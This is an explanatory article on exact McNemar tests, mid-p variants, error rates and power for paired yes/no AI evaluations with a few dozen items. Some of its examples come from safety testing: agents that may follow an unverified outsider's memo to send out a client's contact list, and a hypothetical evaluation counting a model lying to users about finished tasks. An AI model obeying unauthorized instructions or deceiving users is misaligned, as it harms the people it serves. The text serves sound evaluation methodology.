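# Exact McNemar tests and Wilson intervals for AI evaluations with a few dozen paired items

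## Two conditions scored on the same few dozen items

In an AI evaluation, researchers give a model a set of items (questions, tasks or scenarios) and score its responses according to a rule. In a paired yes/no evaluation, they run every item under two conditions and score each attempt yes or no. The conditions may be two models, or one model in two settings, such as with and without a warning in its instructions. "Yes" means only that the outcome of interest occurred, which is usually a correct answer in a mathematics test but may be a refusal or a deceptive act in a safety test. An item with a yes is a positive case.

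Many evaluations of this kind have only a few dozen items, and there are two standard tools for data of that size. The exact McNemar test, which goes back to a 1947 note by Quinn McNemar, checks whether two conditions differ. The Wilson interval, which E. B. Wilson published in 1927, puts a range around a single rate such as 16 out of 40.

Siu, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran a typical paired evaluation in *SudoBench*, which tests whether AI agents, meaning language models that use tools such as email on a person's behalf, act only on instructions from someone with the authority to give them. In one group of scenarios, the agent reads a memo that asks it to send out a client's contact list. One version of the memo comes from a verified colleague and the other from an unverified outsider, and the agent passes the item only if it obeys the first and ignores the second. The researchers ran the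 same 45 items with and without a label stating who wrote the memo and whether the system had verified that person. They call each item a "pair" because it has two versions, but the statistical analysis treats the item as the unit and pairs its result with the label to its result without the label.

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits*, varied the wording of a question instead. In one experiment, they asked a model about 20 steel beams under loads that would make them collapse and 20 sound ones, using five wordings for each beam. Some versions asked for full calculations, and one asked only whether the beam could reach the stated load. The same beam under two wordings forms a pair, but a collapsing beam and a sound one do not, because the researchers' generator drew them independently.

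### Why the sets are small

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, list several small test sets in current use. The AIME, a mathematics competition that model developers often use as a test, has 15 problems. A tool-use test from the software company LangChain has 20 questions. MLE-bench has 75 machine-learning competitions, and LiveBench averages 55 examples per task. Large benchmarks often become small too when divided by topic. FrontierMath has around 300 problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems. One changed answer moves the score by almost 7 percentage points on a 15-problem test and by a little over 2 on a 45-problem test.

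Much of the reason is that good items are expensive to write. Bowyer and colleagues put the cost of CUAD, a set of 510 contracts annotated by law students and reviewed by experienced attorneys, at around $2 million. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, needed nearly 1,000 subject experts and a prize pool of $500,000, according to *EternalMath* (2026). Writing good items also gets harder as models improve. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) points out that a useful question must have a definite answer, be too hard for current models to solve reliably, and take a person only reasonable effort to write. Fewer and fewer questions meet all three conditions, and few people can write them.

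Agentic tasks, in which a model works for minutes or hours with real software, are laborious to build and expensive to run. Each of the 77 hand-designed tasks in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) needs a plausible project, a reproducible solution, robust hidden tests and a grader that can give partial credit. At list prices, an attempt costs about $48 on average across 15 models, and the whole suite costs about $30,600 with GPT-6 Astra, the strongest of them. A paired comparison of two settings of that model would cost twice as much. *AutoformBench* (2026), which tests models on writing advanced mathematics in a form that a computer can check, reports a cost of $125,606 for 3,069 runs, or about $41 each.

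Running costs do not explain every small set. *CFAgentBench* (2026) has forty tasks in construction finance, and five attempts at each cost a total of between $0.78 and $2.98 with the open-weight models in the study, or an estimated $57 at the list price of Claude Opus 4.8. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the average price of running SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, had stayed roughly constant, while the bill for some models had risen into the thousands of dollars. Automatic generation could make items easier to produce. Li and colleagues produced 30 of their 77 tasks with a systematic procedure that starts from working scientific or engineering software. But *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* argues that such methods work only where a formal specification exists, and scale poorly to open-ended reasoning. Small sets are therefore likely to stay common in the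 areas where items are hardest to write.

In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) cites a survey of more than 400 benchmark papers, only 16% of which reported any statistics. Arawjo also finds almost no guidance on which methods suit evaluations with fewer than 100 items.

### The table of paired outcomes

Each item in a paired evaluation has two scores, so it falls into one of four groups. A two-by-two table holds the counts:

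| | Positive under B | Negative under B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive under A | a | b | a + b |
| Negative under A | c | d | c + d |
| Total | a + c | b + d | n |

The count a is the number of items positive under both conditions, b the number positive only under A, c the number positive only under B, and d the number positive under neither. The b + c items on which the two conditions gave different outcomes are the discordant pairs.

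The rate under A is (a + b)/n and the rate under B is (a + c)/n. Subtracting the first from the second gives the paired difference:

(a + c)/n − (a + b)/n = (c − b)/n

The a cancels out of the numerator, so items on which the conditions agree affect the difference only through n, the size of the set. A second summary, the discordant odds ratio c/b, also leaves out n and gives the odds that a discordant pair favours B.

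*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) has a teaching example that compares two methods on the same 20 problems. Both methods are right on 7 problems and both are wrong on 4. The new method alone is right on 8, and the old one alone on 1. The old method therefore scores 8 out of 20 and the new one 15, a difference of (8 − 1)/20, or 35 percentage points.

The same table is familiar in medicine, where studies often compare each patient with themselves. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, use a study of 21 children tested for over-reactive airways before and after a stem cell transplant. One child had over-reactive airways both times, one only before the transplant, seven only after it, and twelve neither time. The rate rose from 2 in 21 to 8 in 21.

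Researchers pair their data because items differ in difficulty. If two models answer separate sets of questions, one may get the easier set. When both answer the same questions, the effects of particular questions cancel out and the comparison becomes more precise, as Bowyer and colleagues explain. Pairing improves precision when the two sets of scores rise and fall together, as they usually do. If items that are easy under A tend to be hard under B, pairing can make the difference more variable.

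### Tests and intervals in plain words

The *null hypothesis* is the assumption that the effect under study is zero. For a paired table, this means the underlying rates under A and B are equal. Both rates include a, so this is the same as assuming that an item is as likely to fall in b as in c.

A *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as far from the null hypothesis's prediction as the observed one, if the null hypothesis and every other assumption behind the calculation were true. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) emphasize those other assumptions in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*. One is that nobody picked this analysis from several because its p-value was small. A tiny p-value shows that the data fit the whole set of assumptions badly, but not which assumption failed. A p-value of 0.01 also does not mean that the null hypothesis has a 1%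 chance of being true.

The *significance level* is a cut-off, usually 0.05, that researchers should fix before they see the data. If the p-value is at or below the cut-off, they reject the null hypothesis and call the result significant. A valid test at the 0.05 level rejects a true null hypothesis at most 5% of the time. A p-value above the cut-off does not establish that the conditions are alike, because the data may fit a large effect just as well as they fit the null hypothesis. This happens often in small sets.

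A 95% *confidence interval* for the true difference contains every value, such as zero, 5 points or 10 points, that a test at the 0.05 level does not reject. Its *coverage* is the share of repeated samples in which an interval built this way contains the true value. Greenland and colleagues stress that coverage describes the long run of intervals, not any one of them. A particular interval either contains the true value or does not. With few items, some methods have actual coverage well below the stated 95%, while others have coverage above it.

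*Power* is the probability that a test rejects the null hypothesis when an effect of a given size is real. It rises with the size of the effect and the number of items, and falls with a stricter significance level. Researchers usually aim for 80% or 90%. An evaluation with 30% power for some effect will miss it 70% of the time.

### A hypothetical evaluation with 40 scenarios

Suppose a developer has 40 scenarios in which a model might do something unwanted, such as lying to a user about a finished task. The developer runs each scenario once with the model's normal instructions (condition A) and once with a revised version (condition B). A positive case is a scenario in which the unwanted behaviour appears.

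| | Behaviour under B | No such behaviour under B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour under A | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| No such behaviour under A | 14 | 23 | 37 |
| Total | 16 | 24 | 40 |

Condition A has 3 positive cases out of 40 (7.5%), and condition B has 16 (40%). Of the 15 discordant pairs, 1 is positive only under A (b = 1) and 14 are positive only under B (c = 14). The paired difference is therefore 13/40, or 32.5 percentage points, and the discordant odds ratio is 14.

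These counts are realistic. When Siu and colleagues added the author label to the memo scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed 14 items it had failed without the label and failed 1 it had passed. Their set had 45 items, so the pass rate rose by 28.9 percentage points. A positive result in their study was desirable, since it meant the model had responded correctly to both versions of the memo.

The two rates alone would not be enough to rebuild the table. With 3 positive cases under A and 16 under B, anywhere from 0 to 3 scenarios could be positive under both. The discordant counts could then be 3 and 16, 2 and 15, 1 and 14, or 0 and 13. The difference in rates is 13/40 every time, but the McNemar test depends on the discordant counts, so readers can't run it if an evaluation publishes only "7.5% against 40%".

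Pairing improves precision, and the same counts can be used to calculate by how much. If each scenario scores +1 when it is positive only under B, −1 when it is positive only under A, and 0 otherwise, the variance of the scores is 15/40 − (13/40)², or about 0.27. If the developer had used a separate set of 40 scenarios for each condition and found the same two rates, the corresponding variance would be the sum of the variances for the two conditions, 0.075 × 0.925 + 0.4 × 0.6, or about 0.31. Pairing therefore reduces the variance by about 13%. The reduction is modest because the behaviour is so rare under A that few scenarios can be positive under both conditions. But the unpaired design would also have needed 80 scenarios instead of 40.

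There are two questions about this table. The first is whether the change from A to B alters the model's behaviour at all, which a developer needs to know to determine whether the revised instructions caused the lying. The second is how much the change would alter behaviour in the target population, the wider set of situations to which the result is meant to apply. Someone deciding whether the product is safe to release needs to know whether the rate in actual use would rise by 5 points or by 50. The source of the 40 scenarios matters a great deal for this second question.

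Siu and colleagues wrote their scenarios by hand, all set in one fictional consulting firm, rather than sampling them at random from a larger collection. They state that their p-values concern whether a condition changes the pass rate on this particular set, and that claims about a wider population are out of scope. They also repeated the work with 45 new items set in a hospital. Each kind of added information again raised the pass rate on the scenarios it was meant for, but the pass rates differed from those in the firm. With the author label, the models passed 49.6% of the memo scenarios in the firm and 56.7% in the hospital. When a user asked for something that might lie outside their permissions and the model could see the permissions list, the pass rate was 51.8% in the firm and 39.3% in the hospital.

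## The exact McNemar test

In the example with 40 scenarios, 14 of the 15 discordant pairs were positive only under the revised instructions. The exact McNemar test treats the 15 discordant pairs as tosses of a fair coin and gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if changing the instructions made no difference.

### From the null hypothesis to the p-value

Suppose the change from A to B has no effect, so each item has its own probability q of being positive, which is the same under both conditions. If the two runs are independent, the item is positive only under A with probability q(1 − q) and only under B with probability (1 − q)q, which are equal. Both are 9% for an item with q = 90%, and 16% for one with q = 20%. Items with q close to 0 or 1 rarely become discordant pairs, but when they do, they are just as likely to be positive under A as under B. One test can therefore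 combine items of very different difficulty.

The same result also follows if researchers draw their items at random from a larger population. The change may help on some items and hurt on others, but if the two rates are equal across the population, a randomly drawn item is as likely to fall in b as in c.

Now take the number of discordant pairs, m = b + c, as fixed, and let X be the number of them that favour A. If the items are independent of one another, X has a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in m tosses of a fair coin:

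P(X = k) = C(m, k) / 2^m

Here C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k pairs out of m. The two-sided p-value is twice the probability of a count as small as the smaller of b and c, with a cap at 1:

p = min(1, 2 × P(X ≤ min(b, c)))

In the example, m = 15 and the smaller count is 1. Fifteen tosses have 2^15 = 32,768 equally likely outcomes. One of these has no heads and 15 have exactly one, so P(X ≤ 1) = 16/32,768. Doubling this gives 32/32,768, or about 0.001. If the revised instructions had no effect, a split of 14–1 or more uneven, in either direction, would happen in about one in a thousand evaluations with 15 discordant pairs.

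The test doubles the tail probability because a split of 1–14 would have been just as surprising as 14–1. The cap at 1 matters only when b and c are equal. With a 5–5 split, P(X ≤ 5) is 0.623, which doubles to an impossible probability of 1.25.

Many exact tests have competing definitions of a two-sided p-value, so different software can return different answers. Fay (2020), in *Exact McNemar's Test and Matching Confidence Intervals*, proves that three common definitions coincide here because the distribution for a fair coin is symmetric. Any exact binomial test function will do the calculation, such as `binom.test(1, 15)` in R.

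The test is called "exact" because it computes the p-value from the binomial distribution rather than a large-sample approximation. Fagerland and colleagues note that this guarantees an error rate no higher than the stated level. However, the actual rate is often far below that level, and the mid-p version of the test narrows this gap.

### Why the items that agree drop out

The p-value depends only on b and c. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026), which compares 19 models with a large-sample version of the test, gives the usual reason, which is that the pairs on which both measurements agree "carry no information about a difference between them". This is true of whether a difference exists and of its direction, but the agreeing pairs do affect the estimate of its size.

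Suppose the developer had run 4,000 scenarios instead of 40 and still found 14 discordant pairs in one direction and 1 in the other, with 2 scenarios positive under both conditions:

| | 40 items | 4,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| Discordant pairs | 14–1 | 14–1 |
| Items that agree | 25 | 3,985 |
| Rate under A | 7.5% | 0.075% |
| Rate under B | 40% | 0.4% |
| Paired difference | 32.5 points | 0.325 points |
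| Exact p-value | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The p-value is the same, but the difference is a hundred times smaller. The 3,985 agreements are strong evidence that any effect on the overall rate is small. They don't weaken the evidence that an effect exists, because they are equally likely whether the few changes that do occur lean towards A or towards B, and only that lean distinguishes a small effect from none. A reader who sees "p = 0.001" without n therefore can't tell whether the revised instructions changed the model's behaviour in a third of scenarios or in one out of 300.

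The exact McNemar test is valid with any amount of dependence between the two results in a pair. Lecture notes from the University of Minnesota illustrate this with the votes of 433 people in two US presidential elections. Of these people, 363 chose the same party both times, so the two votes are far from independent. Of the 70 who switched, 54 went from Republican to Democrat and 16 went the other way, which gives an exact p-value of about 0.000006. The test does assume that different pairs, here different voters, are independent of each other.

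Leaving out the agreeing items can be sensible even when an effect is real. Suppose switching from A to B multiplies the odds of a positive result by the same factor on every item. Fay shows that the probability that a discordant pair favours B is then the factor divided by one plus the factor, however difficult the item is. With a factor of 14, an item with a 5% chance of a positive result under A has a 42% chance under B, and an item with a 50% chance under A has a 93% chance under B. The increases are 37 and 43 percentage points, but for both items 14 out of 15 discordant pairs should favour B. The discordant odds ratio c/b estimates this factor. If the factor varies between items, c/b estimates only a kind of average.

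The p-value depends on the direction of the disagreements as well as their number. If the 15 discordant pairs had split 8–7, the p-value would be 1, even though the outcome changed on more than a third of the scenarios. Such a split could come from randomness in the model's answers or from real effects that point in opposite directions on different items. *Instability Floors* (2026), a study of how to audit AI agents in medicine for bias, reports simulations of the second case, in which the exact McNemar test almost never detected an effect whose direction alternated from one patient description to the next. Counting changed answers would not solve this problem, because the count can't distinguish a consistent bias from effects that cancel out.

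### How lopsided a split must be

For each number of discordant pairs, the table below gives the least lopsided split with a two-sided p-value below 0.05. The last column shows what happens if one more pair goes the other way.

| Discordant pairs | Least lopsided significant split | p-value | Next split (p-value) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | none | – | 5–0 (0.063) |
| 6 | 6–0 | 0.031 | 5–1 (0.219) |
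| 7 | 7–0 | 0.016 | 6–1 (0.125) |
| 8 | 8–0 | 0.008 | 7–1 (0.070) |
| 9 | 8–1 | 0.039 | 7–2 (0.180) |
| 10 | 9–1 | 0.021 | 8–2 (0.109) |
| 11 | 10–1 | 0.012 | 9–2 (0.065) |
| 12 | 10–2 | 0.039 | 9–3 (0.146) |
| 13 | 11–2 | 0.022 | 10–3 (0.092) |
| 14 | 12–2 | 0.013 | 11–3 (0.057) |
| 15 | 12–3 | 0.035 | 11–4 (0.118) |
| 16 | 13–3 | 0.021 | 12–4 (0.077) |
| 17 | 13–4 | 0.049 | 12–5 (0.143) |
| 18 | 14–4 | 0.031 | 13–5 (0.096) |
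| 19 | 15–4 | 0.019 | 14–5 (0.064) |
| 20 | 15–5 | 0.041 | 14–6 (0.115) |

The share of discordant pairs that must favor one side for significance falls from 100% with 6 pairs to 90% with 10, 80% with 15 and 75% with 20. A clear majority can still fall short. In the airway study of 21 children, seven children changed in one direction and one in the other, and the exact p-value is 0.070. *PriorProof* (2026) compares an automatic measure of how novel a proof's technique is with language models on 76 items. The best model setup was right and the automatic measure wrong on 15 items, and the reverse was true on 8, but the p-value is 0.21. With 23 discordant pairs, significance would have required a split of at least 17–6.

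The same paired difference can also have very different p-values. In a set of 40 items, splits of 8–0 and 14–6 both give a difference of 20 percentage points. The p-value is 0.008 for the first split and 0.115 for the second, because chance alone would be expected to produce changes in both directions.

### The floor of six discordant pairs

The smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/2^m, which occurs when all m discordant pairs favour the same condition. With five discordant pairs, this is 2/32, or 0.0625, and with six it is 2/64, or 0.031. A two-sided test therefore cannot reach significance at the 0.05 level with fewer than six discordant pairs, however many items the evaluation has.

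Yang and Wang's original beam questions left two assumptions unstated, and they tested whether stating them would make the model Opus 5 reject more of the impossible beams. It rejected none of 20 with the original text and 5 of 20 with the clarified text, so all five changes were towards rejection, and the p-value was 0.0625. The rejection rate rose by 25 percentage points, but five changes are too few to reach significance at the 0.05 level, even when they all go in the same direction.

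A stricter significance level requires more discordant pairs, at least eight at 0.01 and at least eleven at 0.001. This matters when researchers run many comparisons and adjust the p-values upwards to allow for the number of tests. In another experiment, Yang and Wang told models that they would lose nine points for a wrong answer and gain one for a correct answer. Opus 4.8 went from rejecting 5 of 18 impossible disks to rejecting all 18, and Opus 5 went from 9 to 18. The discordant pairs therefore split 13–0 and 9–0, with unadjusted p-values of 0.0002 and 0.004. After adjustment over 40 tests, the p-values were 0.0095 and 0.14. Although Opus 5 changed in the same direction on every discordant disk, nine such pairs were too few for the result to remain significant after adjustment.

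### McNemar's formula, the sign test and swapped labels

Quinn McNemar, a psychologist at Stanford, did not propose the exact test in this form. McNemar (1947), in *Note on the sampling error of the difference between correlated proportions*, gave two formulas for judging the difference between correlated proportions, such as two percentages from the same group of people, and pointed out that one of them had a chi-square equivalent. Textbooks now write McNemar's statistic as

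(b − c)² / (b + c)

and compare it with a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. The formula follows from the coin tosses. In m tosses of a fair coin, the number of heads has a mean of m/2 and a variance of m/4. Subtracting the mean from b and dividing by the standard deviation gives (b − c)/√(b + c), which is roughly normal when m is large, and squaring it gives the statistic. For the 14–1 split, it is 169/15, or 11.3, with a p-value of about 0.0008 instead of 0.001. The approximation can matter more near the cut-off. Fay gives the example of a 9–2 split, for which McNemar's formula gives 0.035 and the exact calculation 0.065.

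The exact McNemar test is a special case of an older procedure, the sign test, which researchers use to check whether one of two measurements of each subject tends to be higher. They drop the ties, count the positive and negative differences, and compare the split with what a fair coin would give. With yes/no scores, the ties are the items on which both conditions agree, and the counts of positive and negative differences are b and c. *Confidence intervals for difference in proportions for matched pairs* confirms that the calculations are the same, so an "exact sign test" on paired yes/no scores is the same test as an "exact McNemar test".

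The exact McNemar test is also a permutation test. Under the null hypothesis in *Exact Paired-Permutation Testing for Structured Test Statistics* (2022), the labels "system A" and "system B" are unrelated to the scores, so swapping them on any item would give an equally likely data set. The example has 40 items, so there are 2^40 ways to swap the labels. A swap changes nothing on the 25 items where the systems agree. On the other 15, it moves the pair from b to c or from c to b, which leaves 2^15 = 32,768 distinct patterns. Of these, 32 have a split of 14–1 or more extreme in either direction, and 32/32,768 is the p-value found above.

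*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) derives the same binomial distribution without requiring a random draw of items. It considers experiments in which chance decides which member of each pair gets the treatment. If the treatment has no effect on anyone, the outcomes are fixed and only the assignment is random.

The permutation view also shows how to extend the test to data that do not fit a two-by-two table. *Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations* (2026) uses a version for numerical scores that flips the sign of each difference at random, and traces it to R. A. Fisher's 1935 book. With n differences, the smallest possible p-value is again 2/2^n. Yang and Wang used such a test on 40 impossible designs that two models had each answered in two formats. The two models' results on the same design may be related, so they added up the differences within each design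 and randomly flipped the sign of the total. Treating the 80 comparisons as independent would have ignored this possible relationship.

### What goes wrong with an unpaired test

A common mistake is to compare 3 out of 40 with 16 out of 40 using Fisher's exact test, the standard small-sample test for two separate groups. This treats the 40 paired scenarios as 80 different ones. The textbook chapter *Categorical data and contingency tables* explains that methods for two separate groups assume independent observations, so they do not apply to matched pairs.

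In the example, the mistake happens to make little difference, since Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.0012 and the correct value is 0.001. But Fisher's test uses only the two rates, so it would give 0.0012 for any table with those rates. The McNemar p-value also depends on how many scenarios were positive under both conditions. For the same two rates, it ranges from 0.0002 for a 13–0 split to 0.0044 for a 16–3 split.

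The gap is usually wider when the two conditions agree on many positive items. StatsDirect's *McNemar Chi-square and Exact test for Matched Pairs* has an example in which laboratory staff tried to grow tuberculosis bacteria from 50 sputum specimens on two culture media. Bacteria grew on both media for 20 specimens, only on medium A for 12, only on medium B for 2, and on neither for 16. The exact McNemar test gives a p-value of 0.013. Fisher's test on the two rates, 32 out of 50 and 22 out of 50, gives about 0.07 because it treats variation between specimens as noise, even though that variation cancels out when each specimen goes on both media.

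An unpaired test can also give a p-value that is too small. Suppose exactly one of two models is right on each of 40 items, the first on 26 and the second on 14. The exact McNemar p-value is 0.08, but Fisher's test gives 0.013. When success under one condition tends to come with failure under the other, an unpaired test rejects a true null hypothesis too often. Such data are rare in practice, so the more likely error from an unpaired test is a missed effect.

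A different mistake is to enter the paired table itself (2, 1, 14 and 23 in the example) into Fisher's test. This tests whether a scenario's outcome under A is related to its outcome under B, not whether the two rates differ. The p-value is about 0.55, so someone who makes this mistake would report no effect when the correct p-value is 0.001.

### One-sided tests

A one-sided test counts only splits in the direction the researchers predicted. If they expected more positive cases under B, the p-value is P(X ≤ b), without the doubling. For the 14–1 split, this is 16/32,768, or about 0.0005. The minimum number of discordant pairs needed for significance drops to five, since 1/32 is 0.031. Yang and Wang's 5–0 result would have been significant with a one-sided test.

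That makes one-sided tests tempting in small evaluations. *The Search for Significance*, a study of p-values in experimental psychology, points out that researchers should choose between a one-sided and a two-sided test before seeing the data, but that nobody can check whether they did. Researchers may switch to a one-sided test when only that version gives a significant result. Someone who chooses the direction of a one-sided test at the 5% level after seeing the data can reject a true null hypothesis up to 10% of the time.

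Statisticians disagree about when a one-sided test is legitimate. *Determining the power of a 1-sided z-test* argues that a two-sided test makes little sense when theory is strong enough to predict a direction, and cites reviews in which over 90% of some 2,700 published hypotheses were directional. *A randomized, controlled, prospective trial to evaluate the haemostatic effect of Lyostypt*, the plan for a trial of a product that stops bleeding during surgery, gives a stricter rule. It considers a one-sided test appropriate only if a large difference in the unexpected direction would lead to the same action as no difference. The trial meets this condition because surgeons would keep using the standard product in both cases. *How do you design randomised trials for smaller populations?* applies the same reasoning to most trials that aim to show a new treatment is better.

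The stricter rule is safer for AI evaluations because confident predictions about models often fail. Yang and Wang expected Opus 5 to reject fewer impossible beams when a question also asked for additional quantities that had valid answers. They predicted a fall of at least 30 percentage points, but rejections rose from 14 of 20 to 18 of 20. A one-sided test of their prediction would have shown only that there was no significant fall.

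In the example with 40 scenarios, a one-sided test would suit a developer who plans to adopt the revised instructions unless they increase lying, because a fall in lying and no change would lead to the same decision. A one-sided test would not suit a developer choosing between two models, since a large difference in either direction would decide the choice. It also would not suit an evaluation of a safety measure that might backfire, because an increase in the unwanted behaviour would call for a different response than no effect would.

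## Why the exact test is conservative, and the alternatives

In small sets, the exact McNemar test's error rate is usually far below the stated 5%, because a handful of discordant pairs can split in only a few ways. With eight pairs, the only possible p-values are 0.008 (for an 8–0 split), 0.070 (7–1), 0.289 (6–2), 0.727 (5–3) and 1 (4–4). At a cut-off of 0.05, only an 8–0 split in either direction is significant. Under the null hypothesis, this is as likely as eight fair coin tosses all landing the same way, so the test's actual error rate is 0.8%.

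The exact test is *conservative*, meaning that its false positive rate is below its stated level. With 15 discordant pairs, it rejects at a split of 12–3 or more lopsided, which happens by chance 3.5% of the time. The rate is 4.9% with 17 pairs, 1.9% with 19, and zero with five or fewer. The average over all counts from 6 to 20 is 2.7%.

The number of discordant pairs varies from one run of an evaluation to the next. Suppose there are 40 items, the two conditions are equally good, and each item has a 20% chance of becoming a discordant pair. The number of discordant pairs averages 8, but 16% of the time it is below six and the test cannot reject. Weighting the error rate for each count by the probability of that count gives an overall rate of 1.9%.

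The exact test has a low rate of false positives, but it also misses more real effects. Such effects often produce splits like 7–1, which the test never counts as significant.

### Four other versions, on the same 21 children

The airway study of 21 children had eight discordant pairs that split 7–1, so the exact p-value is 18/256, or 0.070. Fagerland and colleagues use these data to compare the exact test with four alternatives.

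The *mid-p* version counts only half the probability of the observed split. The exact calculation includes the observed result in full in both one-sided p-values, so the two add up to more than 1. Halving its share brings the sum back to 1. For a two-sided test, this amounts to subtracting the probability of the observed split once:

mid-p = exact p − P(X = min(b, c))

Here P(X = 1) is 8/256, which leaves 10/256, or 0.039. When b and c are equal, the mid-p value is 1 minus half the probability of the observed split.

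The *large-sample* version uses McNemar's formula, (b − c)²/(b + c). For the children it is 36/8 = 4.5, and the chi-square distribution gives a p-value of 0.034.

The *continuity-corrected* version, which A. L. Edwards proposed in 1948, subtracts 1 from the gap between b and c before squaring:

(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

With eight discordant pairs, the gap can only be 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8, while the chi-square curve is smooth. Subtracting 1 from the gap, half the distance between possible values, brings the approximation closer to the exact binomial result. The statistic falls to 25/8, and the p-value rises to 0.077. Because the corrected test approximates the exact test, it is conservative too.

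The *exact unconditional* test, which Suissa and Shuster introduced in 1991, lets the number of discordant pairs vary. It calculates the probability that 21 pairs would produce a McNemar's statistic at least as large as the observed 4.5. That probability is 7.0% with eight discordant pairs, but 1.6% with seven, 3.9% with nine and 2.1% with ten. The overall probability is an average weighted by how likely each number of discordant pairs is. These weights depend on the chance that a pair is discordant, which is unknown, so the p-value is the largest average over all possible values of that chance. For the children it is 0.035. The pairs that agree affect the result only by adding to n, which determines the range of possible discordant counts. The test requires a lot of computation, and in 2013 only one commercial program offered it.

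On the same 21 children, then, three versions give a significant result and two do not.

### Error rates across 9,595 scenarios

Fagerland and colleagues calculated how often each version of the test rejects a true null hypothesis. They varied the number of pairs from 10 to 100, the success rate shared by both conditions from 0% to 100%, and how strongly the two outcomes in a pair are associated. The results contain no simulation noise because, for each of the 9,595 combinations, they listed every possible table, applied the tests and added up the probabilities of the tables that each test rejected.

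The table below shows p-values for the 21 children, error rates at a stated level of 5%, and the number of pairs needed for 80% power when the true difference is 25 percentage points.

| Version | p-value, 21 children | Mean error rate, 10–30 pairs | Mean error rate, 35–60 pairs | Highest error rate, all scenarios | Pairs for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.070 | 0.90% | 2.10% | 3.67% | 49 |
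| Continuity-corrected | 0.077 | 0.89% | 1.96% | 3.57% | 50 |
| Mid-p | 0.039 | 2.12% | 3.74% | 4.95% | 43 |
| Exact unconditional | 0.035 | 2.51% | 4.08% | 4.95% | 43 |
| Large-sample | 0.034 | 3.52% | 4.35% | 5.37% | 42 |

The exact test's error rate was below 3% in 88% of scenarios. The mid-p version has no proven guarantee of staying below 5%, but its error rate never exceeded 4.95%. The large-sample formula exceeded 5% in 29% of scenarios, though never by more than 0.37 percentage points. Despite its name, it exceeded 5% less often in small sets, in only 3.7% of scenarios with 10 to 30 pairs compared with 52% of those with 65 to 100. Small sets often have too few discordant pairs for any version of the test to reject, which lowers the average error rate.

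These averages make all the tests look somewhat more conservative than they would be in a typical study. As Fagerland and colleagues point out, the scenarios include many success rates close to 0% or 100%, where discordant pairs are scarce. They also warn against planning a study from their sample sizes, which are averages over 15 combinations of settings. The comparison between tests is more reliable. In the 25-point case, the exact test needs six more pairs (14%) than mid-p for the same power.

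Their second data set records whether 161 myeloma patients had a complete response before and after an additional treatment. The rate rose from 40% to 47%, with 22 discordant pairs split 16–6. The exact p-value is 0.053 and the mid-p value is 0.035, so the two tests can disagree at the 0.05 level even with well over a hundred pairs.

They say researchers can use the mid-p or the unconditional test in any situation, and the large-sample formula if small but frequent violations of the 5% level are acceptable. They advise against ever using the exact test or the continuity-corrected formula.

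### Simulations on data like AI evaluations

The scenarios in that study were generic, but Arawjo simulated data meant to resemble AI evaluations, as part of work on a software package that picks statistical methods automatically.

For yes/no scores, the generator used 12 pass rates between 2% and 98%. It also varied how closely two scores on the same item were related, from 0.01 (almost no relation) to 0.95 (near agreement) on a scale up to 1. Most of these values were high because the median in real benchmark results was about 0.75. In some additional patterns, nearly all the disagreements favoured one model. The two conditions had no true difference in the null scenarios and differed by 0.2 or 0.4 standard deviations in the effect scenarios, which is 10 or 20 percentage points at a pass rate of 50% and 6 or 12 points at 10%.

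Arawjo also drew small subsets from real benchmark results, including those of six models on nine benchmarks. Arawjo measured power using the real differences between models. To measure the error rate, Arawjo decided at random whether to swap the two models' scores on each item, which removes any consistent difference between them.

| Yes/no data | Exact | Mid-p |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error rate, synthetic data | 1.0% | 1.9% |
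| – with 30 items | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| – with 100 items | 1.8% | 3.2% |
| Highest error rate in any cell, synthetic data | 5.3% | 7.7% |
| Power, synthetic data | 28.4% | 33.2% |
| Mean error rate, real data | 1.7% | 3.2% |
| Power, real data | 29.0% | 33.5% |

The mid-p test detected about five more real effects in every hundred than the exact test, and its average false positive rate remained well below 5%. Both tests missed about two thirds of the real effects or more, so adding more items would raise power much more than switching to mid-p.

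Chance probably explains much of the excess in mid-p's highest error rate, 7.7%. Each cell, meaning one combination of settings, had only 300 runs, so 7.7% is 23 false positives where 5% would be 15. Chance also raised the exact test's worst cell to 5.3%, even though that test's true error rate cannot exceed 5%. When a simulation has many cells, the highest observed error rate tends to overstate the true rate in that cell. The exhaustive calculation by Fagerland and colleagues is better evidence, and it found no violation of the 5% limit.

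Arawjo recommends mid-p for yes/no data, although the Wilcoxon signed-rank test had slightly more power (35%, with an average error rate of 2.7%). Wilcoxon's test normally compares numerical scores. On yes/no scores, all the nonzero differences have the same size, so the large-sample form of the test reduces to McNemar's uncorrected formula. Its lead over mid-p is therefore much like that formula's lead in the earlier study. Arawjo preferred mid-p partly because its results contradicted the package's confidence intervals about a third as often as Wilcoxon's test did.

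### A guaranteed error rate or more power

Some sources still favor the exact test. StatsDirect describes an exact test as preferable to McNemar's traditional one, and Fay uses the exact version because the approximations can fall on opposite sides of 0.05. For the 9–2 split, the p-value is 0.035 without the continuity correction and 0.070 with it. The exact p-value is 0.065, so anyone who wants a guaranteed limit on the false-positive rate would not reject the null hypothesis at the 0.05 level. The mid-p value, however, is 0.039.

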